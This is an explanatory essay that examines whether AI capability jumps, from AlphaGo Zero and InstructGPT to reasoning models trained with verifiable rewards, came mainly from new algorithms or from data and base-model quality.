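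Handicap games allow a rough estimate of the jump's size. AlphaGo on a single machine won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, after giving it four free moves. By convention, one free move makes up for about one amateur rank, and winning 77% of games is worth nearly one more rank, so AlphaGo was about five ranks ahead. If programs had been gaining roughly a rank a year, five ranks in one year would be a four-year jump by the AI Impacts formula. The version that ran on many machines was almost another rank stronger.

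Some of this came from spending more on hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. Older ratings are also unreliable because programs seldom entered human tournaments, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes.

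The progress after this first step was more unusual than the step itself. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best rating rose by 2,041 points, or nearly nine ranks at the 230 points per rank that DeepMind used. Ratings can exaggerate the difference in strength between versions of one program, and DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to limit this. Even if the true gain was half as large, Go programs improved at more than twice the assumed earlier pace for two years. Under the definitions used here, the first step was a rise in level and the faster progress after it was a steeper slope.

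In chess, the same algorithm made much less difference. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, scoring 64% of the points. That implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, although frequent draws compress the scale. The largest jump on the chess rating list in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate. DeepMind never released AlphaZero for testing on such lists, but a 100-point lead would not have looked dramatic on one. Programmers had spent decades refining chess programs by hand, an approach that had failed in Go. The size of a jump depends on how good the old methods had become, as well as on the new idea.

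### The Yudkowsky and Hanson exchange

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a well-known AI risk institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson argued that an AI's general design, which he called architecture, matters less than a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts, which many firms would build up gradually.

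In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the new program as evidence against this. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it played better. One laboratory had done this with a simple system and without parts from a wider market. Within two years, improvements to the design alone had taken Go programs from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected such fast progress only once AI systems began to improve themselves.

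Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition. But he argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of many tools, where the mass of detail matters more than the overall design. Finding one more tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a few tools will ever be enough. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

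DeepMind's numbers support a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim. Changing the network design while holding the data fixed added about 1,200 points, so architecture mattered a great deal. The human knowledge was unnecessary, but discarding it contributed little of the improvement, since AlphaGo Master had kept it and was already far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how far Go resembles other domains. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system but answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. He wrote that to keep the old view, Hanson would have to suppose that the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn and that an AI could not absorb them quickly. The first supposition has held up well. Self-play from the rules of a game cannot reveal a country's tax law or a drug's side effects, and language models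 learned such things from an enormous stock of human text. But they absorbed that text within months, so the second supposition has not held up.

### Why the games were cheap

The program was given what AlphaGo Zero's designers call perfect knowledge of the rules. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move, so it could look ahead without error. The rules also determined when a game was over and who had won, so every game ended with a correct label that no person had to supply. At AlphaZero's speed of 0.2 seconds a move, one chip played a 150-move game of Go in about 30 seconds.

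Even Go needed different scoring rules for self-play. Human players stop when they agree the outcome is clear, but the usual scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind used Tromp-Taylor rules in training, which a program can apply to any final position.

Self-play in a two-player game also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Neither side wins all the time, so the learner can nearly always learn something from the result. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the method as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

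Few language tasks have the exact simulator and clear rules for winning that Go has. No simulator can show exactly how a reader will respond to an essay, and no rule determines which of two legal arguments is better. Researchers who tried to extend self-play to language models in 2025 therefore looked for language tasks that had some substitute for the rules of a game.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained one model to both write and solve short programming puzzles, while an interpreter ran the code to check that each puzzle worked and that the answer was right. The model got the most reward for writing puzzles that it could solve only some of the time, which imitates playing an evenly matched opponent in Go. Their best model with 7 billion parameters outscored similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it started from a model pretrained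 on a great deal of human text and code, so in that respect it resembles AlphaGo, which began with human games, more than AlphaGo Zero.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a language model by having it play simple games against itself, including a small form of poker. Its scores on mathematics tests improved even though this training included no mathematics problems, which suggests that some of the skill transfers. Since the model's pretraining data had included mathematics, the games may have taught it to make better use of what it had already learned.

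*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, describes self-play without an outside check on the answers. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems and another solved them, and the method treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Scores rose at first. But as the problems became harder, the share of these majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, so the model trained on more and more mistakes. Go self-play doesn't have this problem because the rules determine who won, so the labels stay reliable however many games are played.

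## Instruction tuning and the role of human demonstrations

There are no rules for scoring a language model's answers to everyday requests, as there are for scoring a game of Go, so companies paid people to write good answers and to compare answers written by models. Jack Morris counts these human ratings as the third of his four new sources of data. They support his argument less clearly than ImageNet does, because there were so few of them compared with the web text the models had already learned from.

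### How a base model learns to answer requests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, responded to requests without instruction tuning. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both responses are reasonable guesses about how a web page might continue.

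They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This kind of training normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains, counts only the tokens in the answer.
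2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the second step produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, its loss on a pair is

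loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model is predicting that people will choose it 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, as with Elo ratings.

In the third step, the model tries to maximise

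r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step would give, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

### Results from FLAN, InstructGPT and LIMA

Google researchers had already shown that the first step alone could have a large effect. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing data sets for tasks such as translation and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on the reformatted data and called the resulting model FLAN. To test it on one type of task, they trained it without any data sets of that type.

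FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when the prompts contained no worked examples. Instruction tuning used about 246 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the base model's corpus. It helped much less on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which a base model already does without instructions. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

InstructGPT's best-known result is that OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The contractors were judging how helpful the answers were, so their preferences do not mean that the small model knew more. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several academic tests of reading and translation, though the team reduced the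 loss by mixing some pretraining text into the third step. Training the full-sized InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

Two years after FLAN, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *LIMA* how little tuning data would be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They chose the examples for variety and wrote or edited many of them by hand. Human judges then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models.

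| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with human feedback) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from another project. In a separate test on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality improved the answers, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not.

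Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Part of their evidence comes from testing their model, LIMA, in conversation. LIMA had seen no dialogues in tuning and failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, the new version failed in 1 of 46. They also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

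### Data, base model or a skill already present

The method already existed, so it was not what held up progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) had trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. It used essentially the same loss, which follows a statistical model from 1952, and needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the programs did.

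| Input | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons | 2017 |
| The same method for language models | 2019–2020 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 |
| An early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations | January 2021 |
| InstructGPT as OpenAI's default for developers | January 2022 |

Under Wissner-Gross's lag test, this is evidence that the jump came from something newer than the algorithm. But the base model and the human data were both newer, so we can't tell from the dates which was responsible.

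The case for human data rests on a comparison close to the swap test. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned two copies of GPT-3 on academic collections, one on about a million examples from FLAN's and the other on a million from a similar collection called T0. Contractors preferred the model from InstructGPT's first step to either copy about seven times in ten, although it had learned from only 13,000 prompts. All three models started from the same base and learned by imitation, so the advantage came from the data. Academic collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. However, the test prompts came from those customers, which favoured the model trained on similar prompts.

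Some of this data would also have been hard to get earlier, because a company needed a fairly useful model before it could collect realistic requests. People seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to invent the first ones. Most of the later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT.

Still, demonstrations are hard to call scarce when 40 contractors can write enough of them. ImageNet took a large online workforce two years, whereas a research group could have written 1,000 good answers in 2018. Zhou and colleagues also saw no improvement when they added more examples, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not holding the models back.

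A laboratory in 2018 lacked a model worth tuning. When Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment at five model sizes, tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, and worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a test of whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback.

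| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Success depended almost entirely on size, and tuning made little difference. The content of pretraining matters too. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave billion-parameter models the same tuning on mathematics questions. A model that went straight from general web text to tuning solved 6% of the test problems, while one first trained on another 50 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, solved 21%.

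The small InstructGPT is the main evidence on the other side. At 1.3 billion parameters it was slightly smaller than GPT-2, so base models of that size had existed since 2019, though GPT-2 had learned from much less text. The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A small model can learn to answer the kind of request it trained on in a way people like. Wei and colleagues tested whether models could do new types of task correctly, and their smaller models were not good enough at this.

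Tuning may have given GPT-3 a new skill or brought out one it already had. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that tuning "unlocks" abilities the model already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. It argues that tuning could not teach the model much more because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The small size of the tuning run is weak evidence for this, since a small amount of training can in principle change a lot.

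Prompting GPT-3 without any tuning provides better evidence. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix, text placed before a request, that would make GPT-3 answer properly. With the better prefix, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons instead of 85%. Under the reward model's formula, these rates correspond to a drop in InstructGPT's score lead from 1.73 to 0.90, so about two hours of work on prefixes closed nearly half of the gap. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares several public base models with versions tuned on FLAN-style tasks, and likewise reports an "unexpected convergence" between what tuning achieves and what base models can do when the prompt includes examples.

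InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its tuning data was over 96% English and contained very little code. It could hardly have learned French or programming from so few examples.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong if it means that tuning changes only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples with tuning it on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better on mathematics and multi-step questions. LIMA's human preference ratings could not have revealed this gap because the judges were comparing answers to everyday requests, where tone and layout matter a lot. Whether tuning can add new reasoning ability is a separate dispute, which intensified with reasoning models.

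The evidence best fits the view that following ordinary instructions depended on having a good enough base model, which would already have most of the skill. The tuning method had existed since 2017, and once GPT-3 was available, OpenAI had a tuned version in use within about a year. This weakens Morris's third case. Human ratings made the models much more useful, but web text, the transformer and computing power had already supplied most of the ability that the ratings brought out.

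### ChatGPT's release

Most people first noticed the change when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year.

The people who built ChatGPT did not regard it as a leap. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. His colleague Jan Leike said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman told Manke in an interview that GPT-4 had already finished training, so nobody at the company was very excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model. Willison (2023)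 quotes an account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, but a million people signed up within five days.

Schulman thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use. He also thinks it may have been just reliable enough, since it made up facts slightly less often than earlier models. This resembles the Atlantic flight, where a gradual improvement passed a threshold and a different measure jumped. In November 2022, the number of users rose enormously with little change in benchmark scores.

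ChatGPT also improved somewhat on earlier models. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes the data company Scale AI as saying that OpenAI's previous model for developers had learned only from demonstrations and highly rated samples. Its successor, which used full reinforcement learning from human feedback, came out in the same week as ChatGPT. So Leike's "same basic models" shared the same pretraining, with slightly different tuning. Forecasters could still have tested closely related models months earlier to predict ChatGPT's abilities.

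### Instruction data in pretraining

Even when LIMA appeared, base models had seen more than ordinary text, because the web is full of questions with answers. LIMA's own examples included 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose pages are common in web corpora.

Developers now add such material deliberately. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning in which developers typically blend question-and-answer and instruction data into high-quality general text. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such mixture, which includes a large new collection of instructions and responses.

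Other researchers add instruction data earlier, during pretraining. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing words and was trained on instruction data, including the FLAN collection, from the beginning. The instruction data made up only 2.5% of the two trillion training tokens, but that is 50 billion tokens, and the model could follow some instructions without any tuning. For *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers converted web documents into about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers, 400,000 times as many as LIMA used, and pretrained models on them from scratch.

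Adding instruction data to pretraining can raise test scores substantially. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that finished pretraining the same partly trained model in two separate runs, which differed only in that one run's data included 7% instruction data. The model from that run scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is enough to change public rankings.

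This makes LIMA's experiment harder to interpret if someone repeats it today. A thousand examples may be enough to tune a 2026 base model because it has already been trained on billions of tokens of the same kind. The "brought out" reading may still describe the final stage correctly, but the result would no longer show that a model acquires the skill just by predicting ordinary text. Not every base model has had this training. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that its French-led open model had not learned basic skills such as answering questions before tuning.

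The seven-point gain could mean that instruction data adds ability, or only that it teaches a model how to take a multiple-choice test. The Index team released models trained with and without instruction data, so outsiders can check by tuning each on the same small set of examples. If the gap closes, the instruction data mostly taught the test format earlier. If the gap remains, the instruction data probably taught the model something its ordinary text had not.

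## Reasoning models and why reinforcement learning began to work

Reasoning models solve problems that earlier models nearly always got wrong, so their gains are harder to explain than those from instruction tuning, which mainly changed how models answered. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems and the full version of o1 solved 79.2%. Jack Morris attributes this jump to verifiers, which he counts as the fourth new source of data.

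OpenAI published few details of o1's training. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's AIME score in January 2025 and described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Learning from checked answers

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and used no human-written solutions. Its training repeats four steps.

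1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Nothing scores the reasoning.
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question.
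4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of the others less likely.

If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

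DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for using the required format. When every attempt complies, this adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out.

The update limits how far the model can move at once. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, training gains nothing more from a token in a right answer once the token has become 20% more likely. As with InstructGPT, a penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the current model every 400 steps.

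DeepSeek calls this algorithm GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO made training easier and reduced the compute required, but it probably wasn't necessary.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems out of 30 to about 23. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Both the score and the typical length of an attempt jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The run used 512 GPUs for about eight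 days and cost $202,000 by DeepSeek's estimate.

Some of the AIME score could come from memory, since the base model's training text ran to July 2024 and the competition took place earlier that year. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek applied RLVR to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, and tested it on the 2025 AIME. The model trained with RLVR scored 18.1%, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Neither could have seen those problems in pretraining, so RLVR improved the model's performance on new mathematics.

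### A jump with little or no change in pretraining

OpenAI's models are evidence that a jump can come entirely after pretraining. Lorica pointed out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss. But GPT-4o scores 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and o3 scores 149. Non-reasoning models typically gain 6 points a year, so a 22-point gain would have taken 3.7 years at that rate. The two models were released eleven months apart, so the jump was worth about 2.8 years of progress by AI Impacts' formula.

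Equal loss does not prove that the two base models were equally good, because OpenAI measures loss only on a sample of its own code. OpenAI could have added mathematics or step-by-step reasoning late in o3's pretraining without changing the loss on that sample much. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a better test because they come from the same base model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
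| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1's training also included written examples and rewards based on human preferences, so the table does not show the effect of RLVR alone. But R1-Zero was trained without either and scored 77.9% on the same AIME. The gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer and small on tests of stored knowledge, as we would expect if the later training taught R1 few new facts.

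Reasoning models also spend far more computation on each answer, and that could explain the whole difference. DeepSeek tested this by letting GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts cannot build on one another. RLVR taught the reasoning model to make good use of a single long answer, in which it can notice a mistake and go back.

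### Why the base model must already succeed sometimes

Millidge thinks most algorithmic progress is really data progress, but he calls RLVR one of the few important algorithmic changes of recent years. He still gives data much of the credit. In his view, reinforcement learning started to work once base models were good enough to earn some reward with their ordinary behaviour, so training no longer had to find a right answer by blind search.

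The advantage formula shows why this matters. A question teaches the model something only if its group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group of 16 is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million. The last column of the table shows how many of those attempts would succeed if p never improved.

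| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Right answers in 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 2.7 million |
| 15.6% | 93% | 830,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 53,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 530 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 5 |

At R1-Zero's starting success rate of 15.6% on the AIME, nearly every question would be useful. At one success in a million, the whole run would produce about five right answers, and almost all of the computing would be wasted. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the 15.6% average includes some that the model often solves and others that it almost never does. This variety helps because the model can learn from the easier questions first, and its success rate on the harder ones may then rise enough to provide a signal.

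DeepSeek ran into this limit. It first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which consistently failed to improve on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved a great deal with only 7 billion parameters, probably because of its specialised training in mathematics, so size cannot be the only requirement.

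A verifier also supplies very little information. Each check shows only whether an answer is right, which is at most one bit, so the checks in the R1-Zero run supplied at most 5.3 million bits. That is about 670 kilobytes, the size of a 110,000-word novel, whereas pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from nothing with so little information, but even a small amount can change a model's behaviour a lot if it selects among skills the model already has.

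### Whether RLVR expands what a model can solve

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, the underlying ability came from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does only this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

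A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. In this invented example, training makes one of two problems much easier for the model and the other impossible.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The researchers compared base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family, with versions of them trained by RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1)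 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. In one set, they checked 25 of the hardest problems the base model had solved, and 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. Memorised answers could also have inflated the mathematics results, since a model that has seen a test will eventually recall them. But the same pattern appeared in programming tests, where guessing and recall are both less likely because code has to pass hidden checks and many of the problems dated from late 2024.

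These results count against Morris's claim that verifiers were the new source of ability. They better fit a broader view of data's role, in which pretraining text supplied the solutions and verifiers helped the model find them quickly. The jump is still real, because a person who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1, and 256 attempts help little if that person can't tell which one is right.

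Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms by measuring how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On problems similar to the training set, the shortfall was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. The choice of algorithm made little difference, as the data view would predict, but the large shortfall also leaves a lot of room for a better algorithm.

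Distillation did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek found that a model trained to imitate R1 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while one that went through a long RLVR run of its own scored 47.0%. Smaller models therefore gained more from text containing good reasoning than from a verifier, but R1, which wrote that text, got much of its skill from RLVR.

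#### The few choices that RLVR changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, then ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

| Who writes the answer | Solved in one attempt |
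|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Using the trained model's choices at the disagreements, which made up only about 4% of tokens, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. This estimate is rough because it is based on 120 problems, and its 95% interval is 77% to 109%. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough alone to recover about a third of the improvement.

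So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it made poor choices at certain points. Replacing a small share of tokens can still change an answer substantially, though. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, roughly 250 of which came from the trained model, and one early choice can redirect everything that follows. Deciding where to intervene also required running the trained model at every step.

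With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. RLVR had made the model's answers too uniform, and letting the base model write most of the text restored some variety. This is consistent with the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found. With 16 attempts, however, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the base model solved 30%, so a base model may need many attempts to catch up.

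#### Replies from longer training

One reply is that these experiments stopped too early. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 16,000 GPU hours and about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Progress repeatedly stalled, and NVIDIA restarted it by replacing the reference copy with the current model, resetting the optimiser and sometimes adding new data. By the end, the average single-attempt score had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

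The large gain on puzzles suggests that RLVR can do more in areas that earlier training covered poorly. But these are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions with more tries. The starting model had also learned from R1's solutions, so it is hard to say how much of the final model's ability came from the long training run. ProRL, a related project on prolonged training, reported improvement on synthetic reasoning tasks that its base model did poorly on, which more directly challenges the claim that RLVR never extends what the base model can do.

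### Training on one problem or on random rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated throughout the run, raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. This is evidence that verifiers were not the scarce ingredient, because if they were, the larger set of checkable problems should have raised the score much more.

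Training on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail also worked well, although the base model could already do nearly all of it. The recorded answer was 12.8, but the correct value rounds to 12.7, which the base model gave in 58% of its attempts. The model soon gave the recorded answer nearly every time, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand further steps. Most other problems also worked when the researchers used them alone. The exceptions were problems that the model almost never solved, as the arithmetic of mixed groups predicts.

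Much of the gain from a single problem seems to have come from fixing the form of the answers. When the researchers rewarded the model only for varying its output, without checking any answers, its score rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 in the run that checked answers and reached 73.6%. So the checks may have added only about 10 points. The model from that run averaged 35.7% across six mathematics tests. One problem was enough to bring out skills the model already had, but the experiment doesn't show that one problem could have produced R1-Zero.

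*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved its results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem constructed to combine several subjects worked even better.

Random rewards are an even harsher test of the verifier's importance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. The review sets out three competing explanations.

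The first explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability and affects common and rare tokens differently. Rewards from a coin toss favour no answer on average, so without clipping the pushes up and down should cancel. If ε is 0.2, the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never hit the upper limit, because even a probability of 1 is only 11% higher, but it can hit the lower one. Over many random updates, such a token tends to become more likely, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help. Critics reply that this bias is too small to matter.

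The second explanation is that Qwen had memorized test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment, found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, and attributes such unreliable results to test problems in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that scores barely moved on a cleaner test, LiveMathBench. Answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that the small gains came from a change in format.

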